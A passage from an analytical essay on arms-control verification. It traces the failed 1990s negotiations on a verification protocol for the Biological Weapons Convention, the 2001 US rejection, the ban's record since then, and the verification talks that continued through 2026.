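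Hiding a few hundred artillery shells also could not have changed the balance between the two countries, because each kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. This fits Coe and Vaynman's finding that nuclear states need less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a limit of zero. A secret stock of germ weapons, by contrast, would have given one country a weapon that its adversary lacked.

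The bureaucracies also had different interests. Gorbachev's 1990 decree threatened Biopreparat's reason for existing. The withdrawals of 1991 did not close down the nuclear forces as a whole, and probably came as a relief to the officers guarding nuclear warheads in a disintegrating country.

Russia's interests changed as its conventional army weakened in the 1990s. Its military came to see tactical nuclear weapons as a way to make up for that weakness. Of the 1991 promises, the one covering its ground forces' warheads remains most in doubt.

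## The attempt to add verification and why it collapsed (1991 to 2001)

In September 1991, the same month Bush announced his nuclear withdrawals, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva to review it. Many of them wanted to negotiate inspections. The United States blocked this, arguing that checking compliance would be extraordinarily difficult and that no international body could do it. Ward, who was later deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that Washington would agree only to a technical study.

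### The expert study and the mandate

The study group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its experts listed 21 possible measures. Off-site measures included government declarations, satellite pictures and reviews of scientific publications. On-site measures included interviews, sampling and medical examinations. The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate permitted from forbidden work, what it would cost and how far it would endanger trade secrets.

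VEREX, the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, concluded in its formal *Report* (1993) that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some would strengthen the treaty. Declarations were the measure it most often combined with others, because an inspector can compare a government's own description of a laboratory with what is there. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets.

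Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and the experts did leave hard questions open, including which germs and quantities should count. Their instructions also limited them to science and technology, so they did not judge whether the gains would justify the costs.

Bill Clinton's administration, which took office in 1993, still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the treaty. But it thought a protocol, a binding agreement attached to the treaty, could deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994 a special conference of the treaty's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol.

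The conference worked by consensus, so the Group's mandate had to include something for everyone. Western countries got measures to promote compliance, along with stronger confidence-building measures. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries that worked with China in these talks, insisted on measures to promote the peaceful trade and scientific exchange that Article X promises.

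Tóth chaired the negotiations, which began in 1995 and involved about 55 countries. Russia proposed threshold quantities of germs, below which a facility would count as compliant. Under the treaty, whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, so a threshold could have shielded a small weapons laboratory from challenge. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty simply because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme.

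Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates controls on exports that could be used for chemical or biological weapons. The four countries wanted an expert panel that could overrule a country's refusal to sell such equipment.

The Western countries were divided too. The European Union wanted a system like the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants. Some American officials agreed, while others wanted few declarations, a small organisation and a strong right to investigate suspicions. The US government never fully settled the argument, and Ward thinks this left the talks without leadership.

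By early 2001 the working draft was 343 pages long, with square brackets around all the wording still in dispute. On 30 March Tóth offered a 218-page "composite text" that replaced the bracketed wording with his own compromises.

### How the draft protocol would have worked

*The Composite Protocol Text* (2001) goes through Tóth's draft article by article. Pearson, Dando and Sims, the British academics who wrote it, strongly supported the draft, but their account of its mechanics is detailed.

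The system started with declarations, due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. Each state would describe its defensive work over the previous ten years and any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it became bound by the 1972 treaty. Russia would therefore have had to declare the Soviet Union's legal weapons work, but not the illegal work that followed.

Every April, states would then declare their current biodefence programmes and their maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs. They would also declare vaccine plants and some other production sites, certain plant-disease laboratories, and facilities that did specified kinds of work with listed germs, such as genetic engineering or turning them into aerosols. High-containment laboratories would count only if they were larger than 100 square metres and made vaccines or similar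 products, or genetically modified listed germs. A state that missed its deadlines would lose access to other states' declarations and could face further penalties.

A new international organisation would make at most 120 visits a year to check the declarations. Between 60 and 90 would be routine "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. No country would receive more than seven a year, and every country with declared facilities would receive at least two in five years. Most of the other visits would go to governments that had asked for technical help.

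The visitors could not take samples, and the host would decide how much they saw. If a declaration looked wrong, the organisation's head could ask for an explanation and suggest a further visit. If the host declined, the Executive Council, a body of member states, could order the visit.

For serious suspicions, a state could request a challenge investigation. The Council's voting rules depended on the accusation, and each majority was of the members present and voting:

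| Subject of the request | Location | When the investigation would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of germ weapons | The accuser's own territory | Unless three-quarters voted against |
| Use of germ weapons | Another state's territory | Unless more than half voted against |
| Suspicious disease outbreak | The accuser's own territory | Unless two-thirds voted against |
| Suspicious disease outbreak | Another state's territory | Only if more than half voted in favour |
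| Suspect facility | Anywhere | Only if more than half voted in favour |

A state could call investigators to its own territory fairly easily, but needed a majority to send them into a rival's laboratory. This still improved on the 1972 treaty, which let the Soviet Union veto any investigation in the Security Council. Under Tóth's rules, the United States could have forced a vote on investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Moscow could have stopped the investigation only by persuading at least half of the voting members not to support it.

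Winning the vote would not have guaranteed a useful investigation. The accused state would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would also have had the final say over what investigators could see. Russia had promised access in 1992 and its military institutes had still stayed closed, so there was little reason to trust such a rule.

### The American rejection

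When the Ad Hoc Group met again in July 2001, more than 50 countries endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The State Department's information service, USINFO, published his speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

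Mahley said the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted germ weapons. His first reason was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities to watch, perhaps tens of thousands, and the set changed constantly. Chemical weapons inspections work because the ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so states can list them all, and an unlisted plant is suspicious in itself. Mahley argued that nobody could make such a list for biology.

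The declarations would therefore cover an almost arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. Mahley thought stricter inspections would not help. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

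The other half of the argument was about secrets. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and detailed declarations might show an enemy where its protection was weak. A plant's size can reveal how much a company expects to sell, and its layout can reveal how the company keeps costs down. The draft let hosts withhold such information, but Mahley feared that a firm that did so would look guilty and that hostile governments or competitors would exploit this by making false accusations.

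This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. In Mahley's account, no level of access would have been enough to expose cheating, and even a modest level would have done too much harm to security.

A facility's chance of receiving a random visit depended on how many facilities were open to visits. If a country had 5,000 relevant facilities, all open to visits, and received the maximum of seven random visits a year, each facility would have about one chance in 700 of being visited that year. Pearson and his co-authors expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of facilities. If it declared 50, the chance for each would rise to about one in seven. But random visits could never reach the other 4,950, so the value of the visits depended on whether the declared sites were the ones a violator would want to use.

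Mahley said that the United States fully supported the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, even though it rejected the draft protocol. In USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a transcript from the same day, he added that the ban still bound all 143 members. He also said that challenge investigations could have some value, though not in the form the draft proposed. Asked whether Washington wanted any protocol at all, he said only that "not having this Protocol is better than having one".

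In the 1980s Feith had called the treaty itself unfixable. Mahley's position is more relevant to unverifiable agreements. The United States now held that a ban without inspections was worth keeping and that adding weak inspections would make it worse.

That autumn Washington proposed that members instead make germ weapons work a crime, tighten the security of dangerous germs and adopt a code of conduct for scientists. It also suggested voluntary visits to clear up suspicions. Another proposal went further and would have required members to accept international inspectors if the UN Secretary-General decided that a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack needed investigating. This would have revived the role for the Secretary-General that the treaty's negotiators had dropped.

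### What the protocol's defenders answered

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a scientist who led the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, anticipated most of these objections. In *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before Mahley's speech, she argued that Washington was judging the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the protocol would not make the treaty verifiable in the American sense, but could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

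Rosenberg's explanation of how it would do so came from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants germ weapons would ideally make them in a commercial plant, where buying fermenters looks normal. If it has to declare the plant, inspectors may visit and notice something odd. So it would probably move the work to a secret site, where it has no cover story and any sign of activity looks more suspicious.

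The calculation from the first section shows how this could deter a rival without making detection likely. In that example, the rival gained 10 from cheating and faced an expected punishment of 3. Suppose the protocol doubles the chance of exposure, raising the expected punishment to 6, and moving to a secret site adds a further loss of 5. The total loss is now 11, which exceeds the gain, so the rival complies. Neither change would have been enough alone. The figures are invented, though, and a government as committed as the Soviet one in the 1970s would have valued the weapons far more.

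The evidence on how such visits would work was mostly encouraging. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, while the United States reported none. Rosenberg writes that all 12 led to the conclusion that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect their secrets. But the trials took place at cooperative sites with no violations to hide, so they are better evidence that hosts could protect secrets than that visits would catch cheats. The nearest real test was in Iraq, where UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted. They were good at noticing when a site did not fit its stated purpose but found proof much harder to get.

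Declarations would also have created a baseline. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, quote Mahley telling the 1994 conference that the new measures would provide an "official benchmark" for spotting discrepancies. If a defector had revealed a production plant that its government should have declared, the omission would itself have been a violation. Accusers would not have had to prove the plant's purpose, which is the hardest thing to prove under the 1972 treaty. Declarations would have been more valuable when combined with good intelligence, so the protocol would have complemented the spying that American officials preferred.

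Mahley answered that a violator could hide significant work in facilities that the protocol did not require it to declare. That was true, but the United States had helped to create the weaknesses that it then gave as part of its reason for rejecting the draft. Rosenberg writes that it had demanded exemptions for biodefence facilities and opposed requiring declarations from production plants other than vaccine makers. It had obtained the ban on sampling and the host's control over access during visits. American negotiators also changed the stated purpose of the random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations".

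Rosenberg also warned that rejection would tell potential violators that nobody was prepared to enforce the ban. Rissanen's *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (2001) reports that Australia, a close American ally, said much the same. Mahley replied that the norm would weaken only if governments convinced themselves that it was weakening. This was not very reassuring, because a norm consists largely of what governments expect of one another.

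### Whether the talks would have succeeded anyway

Several other countries objected to Tóth's text. Ward recounts that Russia still wanted its definitions and that Russia and China both wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. Iran said there would be no protocol unless it dealt with export controls. On 4 May a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran, but not Russia, called for a return to the old working draft.

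That draft was far from finished. *Compliance and verification* (2023), a briefing by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), reports more than 1,200 bracketed passages in the draft and rejects the common belief that the talks were close to completion.

However, Iran said in July that a consensus had been forming to negotiate on Tóth's text, and blamed the United States for interrupting it. Rissanen notes that observers suspected a few countries had endorsed the text only because they expected the United States to block it and wanted to look cooperative. Australia said openly that the outcome depended on much more than the American position.

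Ward represented the United States at the talks until February 2001 and had an obvious interest in showing that other countries were also to blame. But their objections are on record, and the Group could adopt nothing without consensus. Even with American support, it would probably not have finished a protocol by the end of 2001, and another round of concessions to Russia and China would have weakened the investigations, the part Mahley thought might be useful.

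American opposition was not inevitable, however. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

Most countries saw no point in negotiating without the United States. The Group spent the rest of its session trying to write a report on its work, but failed because its members could not agree on whether to blame the United States.

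### The review conference of 2001

The treaty's fifth review conference opened on 19 November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September and shortly after someone sent anthrax through the American mail. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused countries by name in the opening speech. According to the text printed in USINFO's *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (2001), he said that Iraq and North Korea were violating the treaty and that Iran probably was too. He also accused Libya and Syria of having offensive research programmes and said that Sudan was becoming interested in one. Syria had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Sudan had not joined.

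*Acrimonious Opening for BWC Review Conference* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Iraq, Iran and Libya angrily denied the charges. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) asked why the United States had not used the treaty's existing procedures. A journalist repeatedly asked Bolton the same question and got no answer. Cuba had used those procedures in 1997, when it called a formal meeting to consider its allegations against the United States.

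On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and hold annual meetings instead. No other country supported this. In *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, Brugger quotes a European official who called the late proposal "sabotage". A State Department official said the conference was already failing because Iran and others would not accept a reference to violations in the final declaration. The delegates suspended the conference for a year.

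The United States also lost measures it wanted. Delegates had largely agreed on several, including national criminal laws and a code of conduct for scientists, but these were to go into the declaration that the conference never adopted. The conference resumed for four days in November 2002, and members agreed to meet three more times before the next review conference, with violations left off the agenda. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, but nobody has formally ended its mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from the verification talks that members revived after 2022, does not change that mandate.

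### Is a weak inspection better than none?

Bolton told the conference that the protocol would have given violators a "stamp of approval" and everyone else "a false sense of security". UNIDIR and VERTIC warn about the same risk, that violators could receive a "clean bill of health".

How much a clean inspection should reassure anyone is a matter of probability. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme, and that a visit would have a one in ten chance of noticing it. If the visitors find nothing, the probability falls only to about 18 percent:

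$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

If inspectors had an even chance of noticing the programme, a clean visit would reduce the probability that it existed to about 11 percent. A weak inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and does no harm to a government that treats it that way. The danger is that politicians will treat it as proof and cut spending on vaccines or intelligence.

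A clean result could also have helped a violator get equipment. Under the export rules that Iran and its allies wanted, a country that refused to sell equipment to a suspected violator would have had to justify the refusal to a panel with binding powers. Ward points out that if an investigation had found no conclusive evidence, the suspect would have claimed this proved its innocence and might then have obtained the equipment it needed to cheat. Tóth's text removed the worst of this risk by leaving out that panel.

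Pearson and his co-authors replied that violators would probably not have joined the protocol, because it would have increased their chance of exposure. If they were right, the protocol would have made few violators look compliant, and a government's refusal to join would have been a useful warning. But the inspectors would then have spent most of their time in honest countries, as Mahley had complained. The Soviet Union had also shown that a violator may join a treaty when it expects to get away with cheating.

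The opposite error was also possible, because a suspicious government may disbelieve a clean result. Iraq had abandoned its programme, but years of UN inspections had not persuaded Washington of this. Bolton still called the programme's existence "beyond dispute" and cited it as proof that even very intrusive inspections could fail. The protocol's brief visits would have been much easier to dismiss than those inspections.

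False assurance was therefore a weak reason for the United States in particular to reject the protocol. It distrusted the countries it was worried about, had its own intelligence agencies and was about to expand its biodefence programme, so $a$, the harm from a lowered guard in the first section's calculation, would have been small. The better American objection concerned $f$, the harm from exposing its own laboratories and companies, but American negotiators had already reduced that harm by winning so many protections. Countries with weak intelligence services and few defences had more to fear from false assurance. They also had the most to gain from any extra information, and many of them wanted the protocol.

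## What the germ weapons ban has achieved without verification (2001 to 2026)

When the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, governments learned that no inspectors were coming. They already knew that one of the treaty's three depositaries had cheated for about 17 years. The years since are a harder test of the norm than the treaty's first quarter-century, when a government could still suppose that other signatories were sincere.

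### Members, laws and yearly reports

The treaty had 143 members when the United States rejected the protocol. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, now counts 190. Four more countries have signed without ratifying, and five have done neither. Few governments want to stay outside the ban, but most of the newcomers probably never wanted the weapons and so gave up nothing by joining. Egypt signed in 1972 but never ratified, and Israel never signed. Both have appeared on lists of countries suspected of having germ weapons programmes, so their membership would be better evidence that the ban influences governments.

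National laws have spread too, partly under pressure from the UN Security Council. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whether or not it has joined the treaties. McCauley and Payne note that only 54 states had reported on their controls by the first deadline, and that some of the reports were cursory. Such laws could raise $n$, the first section's term for the penalty a government faces at home for cheating. But the resolution mainly targets terrorists and smugglers, so the laws it prompts may do little to stop governments themselves from cheating.

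The treaty's confidence-building measures are weaker still. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. In most years since, fewer than half of the members have filed a report, though the share rose to roughly half in the early 2020s. Nobody checks the reports or penalises states that don't file them. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons.

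The ban's clearest success is in what governments say. No state openly claims to have germ weapons, which was already true when Roberts wrote in 2003, whereas eight states openly possess nuclear weapons and several of them boast about it. McCauley and Payne add that various states have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, giving up the right to answer a germ attack with germ weapons.

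Counting actual programmes is much harder. Seth Carus's survey of the century to 2015 covers the years before and after the 1972 treaty, but does not by itself show what the treaty changed. Lists of suspected countries have shrunk. In August 2002 John Bolton said that more than a dozen countries were pursuing germ weapons. McCauley and Payne (2010) cite a list of 14 suspects from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. The list included friends of the United States such as Israel, Egypt and Taiwan. The US State Department's yearly review of other countries' compliance (2025) has chapters on only four of the 14: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

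Ten programmes did not necessarily end. Some may never have existed, and the State Department reviews compliance with agreements, so a country that never joined the treaty has no reason to appear. The United States also chooses whom to name. Bolton once admitted that some states had secret programmes but the United States had not accused them in the treaty's meetings, and that it had spoken to several of them in private.

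Still, nobody has publicly proved that any state started a germ weapons programme after 2001. If a secret programme has a 5 percent chance of coming to light each year, the chance that it stays hidden for 25 years is $0.95^{25}$, or about 28 percent. At 2 percent a year, which may be more realistic for a country as closed as North Korea, it is about 60 percent. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that any one suspect has no programme. It is stronger evidence that there are not many programmes worldwide, because even at 2 percent a year, the chance that ten separate programmes would all stay hidden for that long is below 1 percent. The yearly figures are guesses, but if there were many new secret programmes, another defector like Pasechnik would probably have exposed one by now.

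### Accusations that nobody can settle

The most serious American charges concern North Korea and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the State Department's finding that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The department dates the country's capabilities to at least the 1960s, about two decades before it joined the treaty. In its yearly reviews since 2021, the department has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

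The charges against China and Iran are vaguer. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department accused China of continuing biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024, and of using AI in the work. The department also faulted China for incomplete disclosure. Such research may be legal, because the treaty's ban depends on the purpose of the work.

The evidence behind these findings is mostly secret, so outsiders have to judge them by the accuser's record, which is mixed. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about Iraq in 2002. If they are right about North Korea and Russia, the treaty has failed to stop two governments that wanted the weapons, and neither has suffered much for it. Both were already under heavy sanctions for other reasons, so one more accusation added little to $C$, the penalty for being caught.

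Russia has made accusations of its own. In March 2022, less than two weeks after invading Ukraine, it claimed that American-funded laboratories there were part of a military biological programme. That September it called a formal meeting of the treaty's members, who reached no agreed conclusion. In November it became the first country to use Article VI, asking the Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

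The claim resurfaced in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released documents on what her office called longstanding American funding for laboratories abroad. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that the office counted more than 120 of them. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for the Irish news site The Journal, rejected Gabbard's claims, but Moscow welcomed them. Feshchuk, in *US intelligence documents confirm Kyiv's violation of the bioweapons convention*, a Russian-language report for the state news site Vesti, quotes General Aleksei Rtishchev, head of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops. He called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the treaty and promised to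 take the matter to international forums.

Paying for a laboratory that handles dangerous germs does not in itself violate the ban. The United States had openly funded such laboratories in former Soviet republics for years, to secure collections of pathogens and detect outbreaks. Neither the number of laboratories nor the source of their funding shows a forbidden purpose.

When Russia accused Ukraine of making germ weapons, Ukraine had no neutral inspectorate to invite, because the protocol that would have created one had been rejected. Inspections could have helped to clear Ukraine, as they could have cleared Iraq in 2002 if Washington had been willing to believe the inspectors, though the case for verification usually concerns catching violators. Russia gains from a treaty that lets it accuse others without risk of being proved wrong. Its choice of accusation is also some evidence for the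 norm against germ weapons, since the charge is useful only if people find them disgraceful.

### A norm, or just a poor weapon?

Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the treaty's meetings since 2006, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that germ weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared. He gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The rival explanation is that governments have avoided the weapons because they are hard to make and of little use.

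According to McCauley and Payne, Kissinger argued in 1969 that germ weapons were too unpredictable for retaliation or deterrence and were most valuable to whoever struck first. A government that wants to frighten its enemies will usually prefer a weapon it can display and control.

Whether germ weapons are hard to make is more disputed. McCauley and Payne cite an estimate of about $220,000 for a 200-square-foot laboratory able to produce anthrax, while a nuclear programme costs billions. But making a weapon takes more than a laboratory. Iraq spent at least $100 million on its germ weapons programme. In 1993 the wealthy Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and hurt nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

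Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The treaty banning them has inspectors, but Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite the treaty and a general view that they have little military use. That view evidently does not stop every government, so a similar view of germ weapons cannot fully explain why no state has been shown to use them in a war between states since 1945. The comparison does not support the norm against germ weapons as the explanation either, because some governments used gas despite its strong stigma. A likelier explanation is that gas works within minutes on its targets, while a disease takes days and may spread back to the side that released it. Someone may also have used germs and passed the result off as a natural outbreak.

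Abstention alone does not show which explanation is right. In the first section's example, a state cheats if its gain $G$ exceeds $pC + n$, the expected punishment plus its losses at home. A state that would gain only 2 from germ weapons abstains whether the norm is weak and $pC + n$ is 3, or the norm is strong and $pC + n$ is 11. The norm's strength changes the state's choice only if the gain rises, say to 6, because the state then builds the weapon under the weak norm but not under the strong one.

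The best evidence would therefore come from governments that had a strong reason to want the weapons. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all saw a use for germ weapons, and all three broke their commitment not to develop them, though Iraq had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. But the known cases are a biased sample, since a government that wanted the weapons and held back because of the treaty would leave no programme to discover.

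Internal records could show such restraint. It would be evidence for the norm if cabinet papers recorded ministers turning down a promising weapon because it was illegal, or because their own scientists would refuse to build it or would reveal it. Papers in which experts merely advised that the weapon would not work would be evidence against the norm. Most of the records made public, such as the early advice to the South African and American governments, contain advice of this sort. The relevant archives for the years since 2001 are closed.

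Another test is whether governments make real sacrifices to stay within the ban, such as cancelling a useful biodefence project because it comes too close to weapons work. A state with no germ weapons to retaliate with gives up almost nothing by withdrawing a reservation to the Geneva Protocol.

From what is known, the low value of germ weapons probably explains most of the restraint, and the norm against them adds a little more. A government with a mild interest in the weapons has to weigh a doubtful benefit against lasting disgrace, which may be enough to deter it. Far more governments have a mild interest than a strong one.

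### What happens if the weapons get better

If states have held back mostly because germ weapons have little value, the ban depends on that value staying low. Advances in AI and biology put that in doubt. Guthrie records that in August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the talks on strengthening the treaty, told delegates about recent reports that AI had been used to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

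Each of the old reasons for abstaining could weaken. AI can explain techniques that once required years of practice, so a programme needs fewer skilled people. It could help designers search for agents that survive better in the air, spread less beyond their targets, or get past an enemy's vaccines while leaving the attacker's own troops protected. Kissinger objected that nobody could control the weapon. If designers solved even part of that problem, a government that had thought germ weapons useless would have a reason to reconsider.

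The same changes would make cheating safer. A smaller programme has fewer buildings visible to satellites and fewer employees who might defect, so both $p$ and $n$ would fall as $G$ rose. What an honest state gives up by keeping its promise, $f$, was close to zero for Nixon but would not be after these changes.

There are reasons for caution about this. A government that designs a virus on a computer must still grow it in quantity, keep it alive in storage and spread it over a target. AI can also speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection. Nuclear-armed states will still have a weapon that deters better than any disease, so the new temptation would be strongest for governments without nuclear weapons.

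Looking only at human casualties may also miss violations of the ban. In a UNIDIR article, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) includes threats to agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies). An agent that ruined a harvest or rotted fuel might carry less stigma than a plague, and its user could more easily blame nature.

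The treaty's wording already covers newly invented agents, so the doubt is whether governments avoid germ weapons because of the norm or because the weapons are not useful enough. If they become more useful and governments still leave them alone, that will be the best evidence yet that the norm itself restrains governments.

### How a taboo can make things worse

McCauley and Payne think the taboo could be dangerous even if governments believe in it. They start from Schelling and Halperin, who wanted arms control to concentrate on weapons that tempt an enemy to strike first. Schelling and Halperin focused on what each side could do, because nobody can be sure of another government's intentions.

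By that standard, McCauley and Payne argue, the germ weapons regime went backwards after 2001. States kept strengthening the rule against use while the effort to limit capabilities stalled. Deterrence supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but a germ attack may be hard to trace. That makes the threat of retaliation less convincing and adds to the temptation to strike a feared neighbour first.

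McCauley and Payne's main example is the American policy of preventive war under President George W. Bush. In 2002 the White House said it would act against dangerous regimes even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. The Iraq war followed a year later. One of several justifications was Iraq's suspected germ weapons, which did not exist. McCauley and Payne add that Washington condemned capabilities in hostile states that it tolerated in friendly ones.

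Russia's later invasion of Ukraine fits the argument only partly. Moscow publicised its claims about the laboratories after the invasion had begun, so they look more like an excuse than a cause. Neither war shows that the taboo was decisive, since both governments had other motives. But a weaker version of the argument seems right: strong stigma makes an accusation a better pretext when nobody can disprove it.

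The first section's calculation suggested that a signer can protect itself from false assurance by keeping its defences up, but biodefence can arouse suspicion. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States built a large network of biodefence laboratories, some of them working in secret on what an attacker might do. From outside, such work is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme. McCauley and Payne quote a warning from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, that secretive biodefence could set off an arms race as countries react to one another's suspected abilities. Defences reduce $a$, the harm from misplaced trust, but for this weapon they may also give rivals a reason to cheat. Biodefence carries a risk at home too. The FBI concluded that a scientist from the American biodefence programme, acting alone, sent the 2001 letters.

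McCauley and Payne want to keep the taboo and add inspections. Specialists would compare blueprints with the building, interview staff at work and take samples from air filters and freezers. McCauley and Payne accept that this could cost billions of dollars but argue that a preventive war or a germ attack would cost far more. Their proposal goes well beyond the rejected protocol, which banned sampling on routine visits, and it would have to overcome the same objections about secrets.

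### Verification returns to the agenda

For two decades after 2001, the treaty's members did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022, their ninth review conference created a Working Group with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, national laws, and the trade and assistance that developing countries want. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

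On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised diplomats when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the germ weapons ban by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The US government had called the ban unverifiable for a quarter of a century.

Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, found little substance behind the promise. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no accompanying plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the Working Group's session that December.

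It did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI might help governments to fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", which fell far short of the president's system. He did not mention AI in the final paragraph of his speech, which dealt with verification itself. According to Zanders, the officials sidestepped questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

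The idea has some merit, although the plan lacked substance. Software could compare a country's yearly report with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite pictures, without an inspector entering a sensitive plant. That would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has caused every earlier scheme to fail.

It would not remove the need for access, however. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities and one of them is making weapons. Even a system that flagged a guilty site 99 percent of the time and an innocent one only 1 percent of the time would produce about 101 alarms, of which 100 would be false. Inspectors would still have to visit those sites, and the host country would have to let them in. A hidden laboratory that published nothing and bought its equipment under a false name might never set off an alarm. Governments would also have to agree on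 whose software to trust.

The negotiations have been slow. The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was due to consider the results. Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by February 2026 members clearly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group on compliance and verification, open to all members.

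Delegates disagreed about what that group should verify. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted it to cover every provision, including the promises on trade and scientific exchange in Article X. They also disputed whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. In August a compromise based on the wording of Article I settled most of what the new group would discuss.

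By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5 percent of the draft report, but no part is final until members agree on the whole. They had also left the hardest questions until last. One is whether countries may refuse to export biological equipment, which also divided the negotiators in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes it as still deeply contested. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

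The last five days of talks began in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and told them that AI and other tools were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and quicker to use.

Even a complete success would only give the 2027 conference a recommendation to start discussing verification in earnest, rather than begin inspections. Those discussions would face the same objections as the protocol did. Meyer warned that members might have to wait until 2032 to put anything into effect if the conference only begins a process that needs approval from the next one.

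Some delegates have already begun to wonder whether to use a different forum if the talks fail. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no trade provisions to argue over and could provide a framework for investigating alleged attacks. That would strengthen the ban on using germ weapons, which is easier to police than the ban on possessing them, but possession would remain as hard to check as it was in 1972.

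## The US and Chinese promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking (2015 to 2018)

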